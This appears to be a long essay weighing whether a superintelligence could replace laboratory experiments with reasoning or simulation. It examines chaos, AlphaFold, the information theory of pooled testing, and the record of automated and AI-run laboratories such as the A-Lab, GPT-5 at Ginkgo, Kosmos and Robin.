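AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated what chaos implies for a superintelligence. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. An error the width of an atom grows to the size of a bumper after 12 bounces. At that rate, measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence, because quantum mechanics limits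 how precisely anyone can know the starting point.

Several people on LessWrong objected. One commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* called the step from unpredictability to a limit on skill a "complete non-sequitur". Another, replying to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, pointed out that expert players keep the ball where they can control it, and that intelligence is about steering events as well as predicting them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that this kind of reasoning proves too much, because it would apply equally to people, who also live in a chaotic world.

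These are good objections to the idea that chaos makes a superintelligence harmless, but they are less helpful to someone who hopes to replace experiments with simulation. A pinball player stays in control by watching the ball, which is a form of measurement, and reacting to it. She doesn't have to rely on a forecast made before the ball started moving.

However, chaos is a smaller obstacle to simulating experiments than it first appears, because most experiments aren't about single events. A drug trial measures how many patients recover, not what happens to a single molecule. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January.

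They add that this doesn't always work, because some chaotic systems settle into one of several kinds of behaviour depending on how they start, and in others the statistics themselves change unpredictably. Nobody knows how far this applies to the human brain. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale, from molecules to societies. If single neurons are chaotic in either of these ways, a brain simulation may need much finer detail than a simplified model of a neuron provides. A simulation could still be useful if it behaved like a typical brain, even if it couldn't predict what a particular brain would do.

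### What is in the sample?

Even someone who could solve every equation exactly would need to know the starting conditions. titotal points out that the band gap of a block of silicon can't be given precisely without knowing the block's temperature, pressure and impurities. A phosphorus impurity that replaces one silicon atom in a million lowers the material's electrical resistance at room temperature by a factor of more than a million.

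Cells are far less uniform than silicon. HeLa cells, which biologists have grown since 1951, all descend from one patient's tumour. In 2019 Yansheng Liu, Ruedi Aebersold and colleagues compared 14 stocks from 13 laboratories and found substantial differences in their genes, proteins and responses to the same treatment. A single stock also changed as it grew in the laboratory. A simulation of a HeLa cell would therefore represent only some HeLa cells, and researchers would have to measure the cells in a particular dish to learn whether the simulation matched them.

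This problem often calls for observation rather than experiment. If an engineer measures the impurities in a block of silicon, a computer can predict how the block will behave under conditions nobody has tried. Simulation avoids many experiments when one measurement supports many predictions, as it does for silicon. It avoids fewer for a cell, because measuring most of the cell's contents usually destroys it.

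### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, is the best counterexample to this pessimism. It predicts the shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. Its success shows that the right answer isn't necessarily hard to find just because there are a huge number of possibilities. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. People used numbers like this to argue that predicting the right shape was out of reach, much as titotal uses 10⁸⁴ for salt. Yet real proteins fold within seconds or less, and AlphaFold 2 typically predicts their shapes in minutes or hours.

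The evidence for AlphaFold 2's accuracy is unusually strong because it comes from a blind test. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP competition collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not published, and ask competitors to predict those shapes. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's predictions of protein backbones were typically off by just under one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

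AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures by learning from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, not by solving Schrödinger's equation. The Protein Data Bank is a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. Duraisamy notes that a single experiment to determine a structure can take months and cost thousands of dollars.

The other source was evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit. A computer can compare the same protein across many species to find which positions change together, and those positions are probably close to each other. In effect, the experiments had already happened in nature, and biologists only had to read the results. AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

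A superintelligence might have been able to work out the shapes of small proteins without the archive. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues at D. E. Shaw Research, which builds supercomputers to simulate molecules, folded 12 proteins of up to 80 amino acids just by simulating the motion of their atoms. They didn't have to give the computer the final shapes, but chemists had adjusted the formulas for the forces to fit experiments. Better calculations of the kind behind Skala might remove the need for some of those adjustments. Larger proteins take much longer to fold, though, and nobody has shown that the method would work for most of them.

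AlphaFold 2 hasn't made structural experiments unnecessary. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with crystallography data in 2023. A prediction typically differed from the measured structure by about 1.0 ångström, whereas two measurements of the same protein in different crystals differed by about 0.6. They concluded that the predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them. Drug designers often need the details that the predictions get wrong. For many other purposes, such as guessing what an unfamiliar protein does, the prediction is good enough without an experiment.

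AlphaFold 2 therefore supports the claim that a machine can predict most new measurements if it has enough good earlier ones of the right kind. This is a more limited claim than Dirac's remark might suggest. How often this will happen in other fields depends partly on how many have an archive as large and consistent as the Protein Data Bank.

### Cells

Cell biology doesn't yet have a shared collection of measurements like the one for protein structures. A protein usually has one main shape, so a single measurement is useful to everyone, but the effect of switching off a gene depends on the type of cell, its surroundings and how long the experimenter waits.

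One approach is to simulate a cell from its known parts. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford published a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. The model drew on more than 900 publications. It correctly predicted whether the cell could survive without a given gene about 79% of the time. Simulating one division took around ten hours, about as long as the real bacterium takes to divide. A human cell has nearly forty times as many genes, and biologists have measured what they do far less completely.

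The other approach is to learn from data, as AlphaFold did. Several groups have trained large neural networks on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells, hoping that the networks would predict what happens when someone changes a gene. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models in *Nature Methods* in August 2025. They used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from the results for all the individual genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

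The baseline was a simple rule that assumes the two genes don't interact. If one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and the other triples it, the rule predicts that together they will increase it sixfold. All seven models had larger errors than this rule. They were also no better at finding the pairs that did interact, which is the main reason to want a model. When the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in the training data, none consistently did better than a simple linear formula or the average effect in that data.

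Later results are more favourable to the models. Henry Miller and colleagues argued in October 2025 that some common metrics give good and useless models nearly the same score, and that deep-learning models beat uninformative baselines on better metrics. The choice of metric may explain part of the disappointing result, but not why the models failed to find the interacting pairs.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested which kinds of data improve a linear formula's predictions. Information learned from a large atlas of undisturbed cells improved them only slightly. Information from experiments that changed genes in a different type of cell helped more. An atlas shows which genes are active together, but not which of them control the others.

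The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used much more data of the second kind to train State, a model it released in June 2025. State learned from over 100 million cells that experimenters had treated with drugs or genetic changes, as well as from undisturbed cells. The institute reported that State was about twice as accurate as earlier models at identifying which genes a treatment affects. In its main tests, State predicted how a treatment would affect one type of cell after learning how that treatment affected other types, so someone had already tried each treatment in a laboratory.

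## How could a more intelligent researcher manage with fewer experiments?

When neither old data nor a simulation can settle a question, someone has to run an experiment. But a better researcher may need far fewer experiments, which is probably the best answer to Kelly.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their answer in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* by conceding that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast.

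They think the comparison makes the problem look worse than it is, because a researcher can often think harder and experiment less. They suggest six ways to do this:

- Reread old data, which may already contain the answer.
- Find a test that is as reliable but quicker.
- Run many quick, unreliable tests side by side instead of a slow, reliable one.
- Combine several tests in one experiment and untangle the results by calculation.
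- Build apparatus that does the experiments faster.
- Make something that will work whichever of the leading guesses is true, and skip the test.

People already make this kind of trade. Software engineers try things out constantly because a failed program costs little, whereas the designers of a space probe spend years getting it right before launch. (They also spend much of that time testing its parts on the ground.)

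Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein's use of Mercury's orbit as an example of rereading old data. Their example of building something that works whether or not a theory is right is the GPS satellites, which they say had two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. The history is slightly different. A test satellite launched in 1977 carried a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the amount relativity predicts, and then switched it on. Preparing for both outcomes let them launch before they knew whether the correction was needed, but they still measured the effect.

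This approach also takes much more work as the number of uncertain parts grows. If a designer has ten guesses about one uncertain part of a machine, there are ten cases to allow for. With six such parts that affect one another, there are a million.

### What one experiment is worth

Combining tests has the best theory behind it. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much information it is likely to provide, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. The measure is now called expected information gain:

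expected information gain = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after.

The average covers every possible result, weighted by how likely the researcher thinks it is. Uncertainty is measured in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

which is simply log₂(*N*) when there are *N* equally likely possibilities.

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and nobody has any idea which. The uncertainty is log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. If a researcher tests a single compound, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the right one and reducing the uncertainty to zero. Otherwise 1,023 candidates remain, and the uncertainty is still 9.9986 bits. On average, she gains about 0.011 bits of information. If she instead mixes 512 of the compounds and tests the mixture, either result leaves 512 candidates, or 9 bits of uncertainty,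 so she gains 1 bit, about 90 times as much.

Testing the compounds one at a time could take 1,023 tests, but the researcher can find the active one with ten tests by pooling them. She gives each compound a different ten-digit binary label, as in Eberhardt and colleagues' scheme for finding causes, and makes one pool for each place in the label, containing every compound with a 1 there. If she writes 1 for each pool that kills the bacterium and 0 for each that doesn't, the ten results, in order, give the label of the active compound. She can run all ten tests at once, because no pool depends on the result of another.

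Armies and hospitals have used simpler versions of this for decades. Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples in 1943, when the US army was screening recruits for syphilis. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) describes his proposal and explains why nobody can manage with fewer than ten tests here. A yes-or-no test provides at most one bit of information, so resolving ten bits of uncertainty takes at least ten tests.

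Errors raise the number. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it carries only

1 + 0.1 log₂(0.1) + 0.9 log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits,

and 10 / 0.53 is about 19 tests. Even that is optimistic for someone who wants to be confident. With the best possible set of 19 pools chosen in advance, the researcher would still name the wrong compound at least 23% of the time. To be right 99% of the time, she needs at least 35. If she can choose each pool after seeing the earlier results, she needs only about 24 on average, going by a formula in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) that becomes exact for very long lists. But then she has to wait about 24 times instead of once.

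So good planning cuts the number of tests from 1,023 to a few dozen at most, but the researcher could do without tests only if she supplied all ten bits by thinking. Suppose her knowledge of chemistry lets her rule out half of the compounds in advance. This could save her 512 tests if she tests compounds one at a time, but it saves only one if she pools them and the tests are reliable.

Planning like this is often hard because, as Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) explain in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a computer usually has to simulate many possible results and work out what the researcher would conclude from each. With the traditional sampling method, halving the error in the estimated gain takes about eight times as much computation. This helps the case for superintelligence, since such a machine would have abundant computation. Existing algorithms already save experiments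 in materials science, where Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, found a median sixfold saving over reference strategies such as choosing experiments at random.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

The ten tests work only because the researcher knows that exactly one compound is active. When that assumption is false, she can calculate correctly and still name an inactive compound. If no compound is active, all ten results are negative, and she names the compound labelled 0000000000. If the compounds labelled 0000000001 and 0000000010 are both active, the results give 0000000011, and she names a third compound, which is inactive.

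She can guard against this by making ten more pools, each with the compounds that have a 0 in a given place. If exactly one compound is active, exactly one pool in each pair will kill the bacterium, so two positives or two negatives in a pair reveal the mistake without any extra wait. Finding several active compounds takes more tests. If ten were active, there would be about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, and telling them apart would take at least 79 yes-or-no tests.

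This safeguard helps because she thought of the possibility. When the truth is missing from the researcher's model, choosing experiments by expected information gain can make things worse. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes a straight-line relationship between two quantities. The most informative measurements are then always at the two ends of the range. A researcher who assumed that a drug's effect followed a straight line would test only the lowest and highest doses, and would never learn that the drug helps at moderate doses and harms at high ones.

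A superintelligence would presumably consider more explanations than a person would, and use some of its tests to check its own assumptions. This seems like a good answer to the straight-line problem, but the checks add to the number of experiments and can't cover everything. Cavendish had considered warm air as a cause of the creeping arm, but he thought it improbable until he put lamps under the weights.

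### Eight compounds to a well

Real compounds are harder to pool than labels. In a pool of 512, each compound may be too dilute to have an effect. *Considerations for designing chemical screening strategies in plant biology* warns that compounds can also react with each other, or have opposite effects on the organism. Li, Precup and Perkins (2014) note in *Pooled Screening for Synergistic Interactions Subject to Blocking and Noise* that one ingredient can hide the effect of another.

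Researchers therefore use much smaller pools. In *Design and Analysis Strategies for Pooling in High Throughput Screening*, Smucker, Brennan and colleagues (2026) put eight compounds in each well of a plate while looking for new antibiotics. That limit alone removes most of the theoretical saving. With at most eight compounds per pool, finding one active compound among 1,024 takes 228 error-free tests in a single batch. If the researcher waits for a second batch, it can take as few as 130, because she can first find the group of eight that contains the active compound and then search within it using three more tests.

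Smucker and colleagues checked their method by including a known antibiotic among the compounds. They could identify it when they tested 640 compounds in 320 wells, with each compound in four wells, but they missed it when they tested 960 or 1,280 compounds in the same number of wells. Compared with testing each compound once in its own well, pooling the 640 compounds halved the number of wells and gave four measurements of each compound.

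The researchers then screened 10,240 new compounds and found eight promising ones, none confirmed so far. The lack of a confirmed hit is only weak evidence against pooling, because they expect that as few as one compound in 100,000 may work, and an earlier screen of 10,000 compounds, tested one to a well, hadn't produced a confirmed hit either.

Pooling has worked better in genetics. In *Scalable genetic screening for regulatory circuits using compressed Perturb-seq*, Yao, Binan and colleagues (2023) switched off 598 genes in human immune cells, mostly one gene per cell, to measure how each change affected the activity of other genes. The usual method isolates single cells in tiny droplets and reads their gene activity. Yao and colleagues loaded far more cells, so that many droplets held several, and then calculated the effect of each change. They matched the accuracy of the usual method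 at roughly a tenth of the cost.

This works because most genes affect only a few groups of other genes, so the computer has fewer effects to separate. But pooling did not speed up the cells. As in the ordinary version of the experiment, they spent three days maturing and another three hours responding to a bacterial toxin before researchers could measure them.

### Quicker tests and quicker machines

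Suppose a reliable test takes a month, while a rough one takes a day and is wrong a fifth of the time. If a researcher runs 13 rough tests side by side and goes with the majority, she saves four weeks and will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But this assumes that the tests go wrong independently. If all 13 use the same type of cell, and that cell lacks an enzyme that makes the drug poisonous in people, they will all fail to detect the danger. Running more copies of the same test won't reduce this systematic error.

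Laboratories already run many tests in parallel, too. According to *poolHiTS*, they were routinely screening more than 100,000 compounds a day by 2008. A superintelligence could add more robots, but it would be building on that capacity.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI getting faster apparatus by ordering a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug the AI wants to try, or one that responds to radio signals, so that the AI doesn't have to wait for people to carry out its instructions. Either might save a lot of time once it worked, but developing it would presumably take ordinary experiments first.

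Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the sequence of human DNA. They say that people expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion, and that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. NHGRI, the US institute that helped lead the work, gives similar figures. Its *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) reports that the project finished two and a half years early and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. But a later NHGRI fact sheet, *Human Genome Project*, says that exact accounting was difficult and that most people put the true cost close to $3 billion, so the saving is less certain than the early finish.

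Yudkowsky and Soares also say that most of the genome was mapped in the final two years, thanks to better methods and equipment. Their timing is a little off, because the consortium had a working draft of most of the genome by June 2000, nearly three years before the project ended. It had produced more than 60% of the sequence in the previous six months, according to NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000). Only 24% was finished, so most of the checking and gap-filling came later. If anything, the correct figures help their argument, because they show an even more sudden burst of speed.

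The burst owed a lot to new machines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive* credits automated sequencers that had recently gone on sale and better ways of handling DNA fragments. According to the laboratory's *Research Goals*, by late 2002 the project could finish more than 1,400 million DNA letters a year for under nine cents each, compared with a goal of 500 million for under 25 cents each. Rivalry may have helped too. Progress Educational Trust's *human genome project ahead of schedule* reports that some researchers attribute the earlier deadline for the draft partly to a race with commercial sequencing.

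So the project is a fair example of people finding what slows them down and fixing it, but it was also unusually easy to speed up. Laboratories could cut the genome into pieces and read thousands of them at once, without having to understand one before reading another. Everyone also knew what a finished answer would look like. Even so, the project took only about a sixth less time than planned. It also left 8% of the genome unread, because no machine could reliably read certain complex or repetitive stretches. Another consortium filled those gaps in March 2022, 19 years later.

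### Steps in order, and effects that take years

Some questions don't allow pooling. Suppose a drug becomes toxic to cells above a certain dose, the threshold could be in any of 1,024 places, and each test shows only whether one dose is toxic. A researcher can test the middle dose, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on. This takes ten tests, but each is a serial step that can't start until she has the previous result. To get the answer in one batch, she needs 1,023 tests. *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries* (Lecomte, Ódor and Thiran, 2020) gives the general rule that *n* possible places require about log₂(*n*) tests in sequence or about *n* at once.

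She could also compromise by testing 31 evenly spaced doses at once, then 31 more within the gap where toxicity begins. If each test takes a day, her choices include 10 tests in ten days, 62 tests in two days and 1,023 tests in one day. A superintelligence with plenty of laboratories could therefore finish sooner by running more experiments.

The number of experiments required rises steeply in more complicated research. If each experiment has ten possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment, preparing for every path through a chain of ten takes more than a billion experiments, nearly all of which would turn out to be unnecessary. More laboratories won't help if a later experiment requires something that an earlier one produces, such as the offspring of a treated animal.

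The effect may also take years to appear, and expected information gain doesn't account for how long an experiment takes. If 1,024 treatments each needed a ten-year trial, testing them one after another could take more than 10,000 years. Ten perfect pooled trials, all run at once, would still take ten years.

An American trial shows the difference on a smaller scale. Starting in 1982, researchers assigned 22,071 doctors at random to take aspirin or a placebo, and separately to take beta carotene or a placebo. Every doctor was in both experiments, so the researchers needed only one group of people to answer two questions. After about five years, they found that the doctors taking aspirin had had 44% fewer heart attacks. It took 12 years to find that beta carotene, which people hoped would prevent cancer, made no difference.

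The remaining hope is to find an early sign that predicts the late result, which sometimes works but can go badly wrong. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning of sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In a randomised trial reported in 1989, 7.7% of the patients on two of these drugs died within about ten months, against 3.0% of those on a placebo, even though the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. A researcher who judged the drugs by their effect on heartbeats would have recommended them, though one with a much better understanding of the heart might have predicted the deaths.

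## What have AI systems achieved when they run experiments themselves?

A closed-loop laboratory is one in which software chooses an experiment, machines run it, and the result guides the next choice. Suppose the goal is to find the mixture of chemicals that makes the most of some protein. The work goes like this:

1. The software proposes a batch of mixtures, using what it has learned from published work or earlier results.
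2. Another program checks that the machines can make them, for instance that the liquids will fit in the wells of a plate.
3. Robots measure out the liquids, keep the plates warm and carry them to an instrument that measures the protein.
4. The software analyses the measurements and proposes the next batch.

Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that automated laboratories now work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. People still choose the goal, prepare the chemicals, and load and repair the machines. Asimov Press notes that most of these laboratories handle only one kind of experiment.

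A closed-loop laboratory can speed up research by needing fewer experiments, finishing each one sooner, or running more of them. Only a reduction in the number needed shows that reasoning has replaced some experiments.

### Adam and the A-Lab

Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth University in Wales built the robot scientist Adam to find out which yeast genes code for certain enzymes. Adam's software used a model of yeast metabolism to pick candidate genes. The robot then grew strains without those genes on different nutrients and compared their growth. In 2009 the team reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. Adam could start more than 1,000 growth experiments a day, but each lasted up to five days, so much of its speed came from running many at once.

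In 2004, a forerunner of Adam provided better evidence about reasoning. Its strategy for choosing experiments performed about as well as people did, and cost about a hundredth as much as choosing at random and a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment.

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes and heats powders to make inorganic materials. In 2023 its builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, and they described these materials as novel. It tried 355 recipes, and 37% of them worked. Software trained on published recipes proposed the first attempts, which produced 35 of the 41 materials. The closed loop, in which the system adjusted recipes that had failed, added only six.

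Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues then examined the products and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The software had identified each product from the way it scattered X-rays, and Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues found this analysis unreliable. The predictions also assumed that each element in a crystal occupies its own positions, whereas similar elements often share positions at random. Many of the supposedly new materials were probably known ones with this kind of disorder. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, conceded that a person could analyse the samples better, but said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

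The work did show that robots can make many powders quickly. But misreading the X-ray data was a systematic error, so making more powders would only have repeated it.

### Fewer experiments than whom?

Adesiji and colleagues found that software reduced the number of experiments by a median factor of six, which is still the best evidence that software can reduce it. The individual factors range from 1.3 to 100, but most come from comparisons with random choice or another simple rule, and experienced chemists rarely choose experiments at random. Only seven of the 33 factors come from new physical experiments, and the rest come from replaying old data or from computer models.

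One of the seven involved a search for a tough 3D-printed structure. The software found a better design than any in a regular grid of 600, with one-eighteenth as many experiments as the grid required.

Software reduces the number of experiments by less when compared with people, at least in simple cases. In a simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, experts needed 13 or 14 tries and the software needed ten. In a harder test, software competed with 50 expert chemists to improve the yield of a reaction, using results that a laboratory had already collected. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because of their knowledge of chemistry. By the 15th experiment the software had overtaken them, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

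So software can make some experiments unnecessary by choosing better ones. In all these cases, though, someone had already decided what to vary and what to measure. Adesiji and colleagues also found that software's advantage over random choice shrinks in long searches, because the order of the experiments matters less once the software has tried enough of the possibilities.

### Thirty thousand mixtures

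*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a much larger search, in which Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. GPT-5 had to find a mixture that made a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible through cell-free protein synthesis, which uses an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells.

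The work took six rounds over six months. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds, and 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates for the whole project. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the larger total. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

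The improvement is real, but it wasn't all due to GPT-5. After the third round, the researchers changed the DNA, improved the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the $698 recipe. The results then improved sharply, but there is no way to tell how much each change contributed.

The extract and the DNA also made up more than 90% of the cost of the published recipe, and GPT-5 didn't choose the amount of either. The standard procedure put the same amounts in every well, with a sixth less extract and about 40% less DNA than the published recipe. On the paper's figures, if the yield had stayed the same, these cuts alone would have lowered the cost to about $560 a gram, achieving roughly half of the total saving. But the yield might have fallen without GPT-5's better mixtures.

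Some evidence suggests that GPT-5's reasoning helped. Before it saw the published recipe, it suggested several of the ingredients that had made that recipe cheap, including ribose and simpler building blocks for RNA. But having another language model criticise and rank the designs made no clear difference. The researchers used this ranking for the first three rounds, then chose among valid designs at random for the next two, and the cost kept falling.

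Nobody ran a random or human-designed search on the same equipment, so we don't know whether GPT-5 needed fewer experiments. Smith and colleagues emphasise how many experiments they could run, though each reaction still usually took 20 hours.

Those 20 hours were not the main source of delay. If all the plates in a round had run at once, the six rounds of reactions would have taken only five days of the six months. Early on, copies of the same mixture gave results that varied by more than 40%. People had to reformulate some chemicals so the machines could dispense them accurately, and buy ingredients that GPT-5 specified. A faster and more reliable laboratory could have saved a lot of time without speeding up the reactions, which supports Anissimov's side of the argument with Kelly.

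Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed. In one, a unit conversion error left the wells with only two sugars and therefore no protein. The final recipes may not work as well for other proteins. When the researchers tried one on 12 others, they could see six with a standard test and detect nine with another. OpenAI also lists as a limitation the need for experienced people to improve the procedure and handle the chemicals.

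### Nine guesses about yeast

King has returned to studying yeast with a more open-ended system. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes it as an updated version of Eve, the robot King built after Adam to look for drugs.

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses about yeast and tests them using robots. The software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and combined them with measurements of amino acids in thousands of strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses. One was that cells with less of the amino acid arginine resist caffeine better. Language models designed experiments to test the chosen hypotheses, and robots grew the cells and measured the chemicals inside them. People prepared the solutions, moved some plates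 and files between machines, and checked that the experiments were safe.

The effect on growth was in the predicted direction for three of the nine hypotheses with reported results. The chemical inside the cells also changed as predicted for only one of those three. In one of the failures, the system predicted that extra lysine would make yeast more sensitive to concentrated sugar, but the lysine protected the cells instead.

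Yeast is one of the most studied organisms, and for each amino acid the system tested the hypothesis it had rated highest. Yet most of its predictions about growth were wrong or had unclear results. This supports Kelly's claim that existing data often aren't enough, but the evidence is modest because nine is a small number and the software assumed straight-line relationships. A better reasoner might have made better predictions from the same facts.

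Two of the nine hypotheses show how the loop can use earlier results. For one, the software analysed measurements from an experiment with formic acid, which is toxic to yeast, and predicted that the chemical aminoadipate would help the cells survive it. A new experiment partly confirmed this. The other hypothesis was that the amino acid proline would make formic acid more harmful. Before testing it, the researchers searched the system's database and found that the system had already used proline with formic acid as a control. Those data contradicted the hypothesis, so the researchers could give it a low priority for testing, and the old data took the place of one new experiment.

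### AI scientists without laboratories

Several of the best-known AI scientists don't operate any laboratory equipment. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, analyses data that people have already collected. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it spends up to 12 hours writing code and reading papers, about 1,500 in an average run (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). Research groups that worked with it estimated that a full run did about six months of their own work. The developers estimated about four months, based on how many papers it read and analyses it ran.

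Expert scientists checked 102 statements from three of Kosmos's reports and found 79% accurate. Accuracy was 86% for statements from data analysis and 82% for statements from the literature, but only 58% for statements that interpreted and combined the two, which is the part of the work closest to discovery.

One test of Kosmos shows how missing data can limit a system that works quickly. Researchers had measured chemicals in the brains of 17 mice to learn how cooling protects the brain. Kosmos concluded that cooled brains recycle more of the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which the researchers had also found in work that was then unpublished. It also tried to rule out that the brains were making more of these building blocks from scratch. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how quickly the brain was making or using it, and more analysis could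 not have supplied those rates. Mitchener and colleagues therefore say that this second conclusion isn't definitive.

Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses, and its software agents criticise and rank them, but people do the experiments. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that the system worked out a mechanism of gene transfer between bacteria that had taken human scientists years to solve. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had already found the mechanism in the laboratory but had not published it. After two days, the co-scientist's top suggestion matched their finding that certain pieces of DNA spread between species by using the tails of different viruses.

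The suggestion is impressive, and a good hypothesis at the start might have saved the team years of following wrong leads. However, the co-scientist had access to a paper the team had published in 2023, which contained a large part of the idea. The team also knew the suggestion was right only because they had done the experiments.

In other tests, researchers used the co-scientist to look for new uses for existing drugs. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, uses it to look for drugs against liver scarring. PsyPost reports that some of its candidates reduced scarring in a laboratory model.

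Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, comes closer to a closed loop because it also analyses the results and proposes the next experiment. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and proposed drugs that might do so. The work then went through three steps:

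- People tested ten of the drugs on cells, and Robin found from the data that one of them helped.
- Robin proposed measuring how that drug changed the activity of the cells' genes. The results showed more activity in a gene for a pump that removes fats from the cells.
- Robin used the first results to propose more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma, another eye disease.

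People did all the physical work. The project, including building Robin, took two and a half months. The version published in *Nature* in May 2026 adds tests on human retinal cells and a second possible treatment, which works through the cells' daily rhythm.

Ten drugs is a very small first round compared with the thousands in an ordinary drug screen, so reading the literature may well have saved many experiments. But Robin chose among drugs that people had already studied, and no one compared its ten with the ten an eye specialist would have chosen. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers acknowledge that the result isn't yet a "move-37" moment (a reference to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo) and that the treatment needs further validation. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Robin and the co-scientist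 both expect a scientist always to be involved.

### Can AI do science on its own?

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that current systems are useful collaborators but can't do natural science by themselves. They give four reasons:

- **Choice of problem.** AI favours questions with plenty of data and an easily measured goal, and people still have to decide which questions matter.
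- **Missing knowledge.** Language models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical skill of laboratory work.
- **Lack of variety.** Training models to give answers that people like pushes them towards ideas that most people already accept.
- **Poor tests.** Most benchmarks reward a single correct prediction, whereas a real investigation requires researchers to keep changing their plans as results come in.

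To test how varied AI-generated hypotheses are, researchers gave 12 models from four developers about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. Answers from different developers' models were nearly as similar to each other as repeated answers from the same model. By one measure, ten hypotheses from a single model about a materials paper contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6.

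So asking several models adds little variety to the ideas. But it is hard to judge how bad this is without knowing how varied ten scientists' ideas would be after reading the same paper. A narrow set is also less of a problem if the ideas are right.

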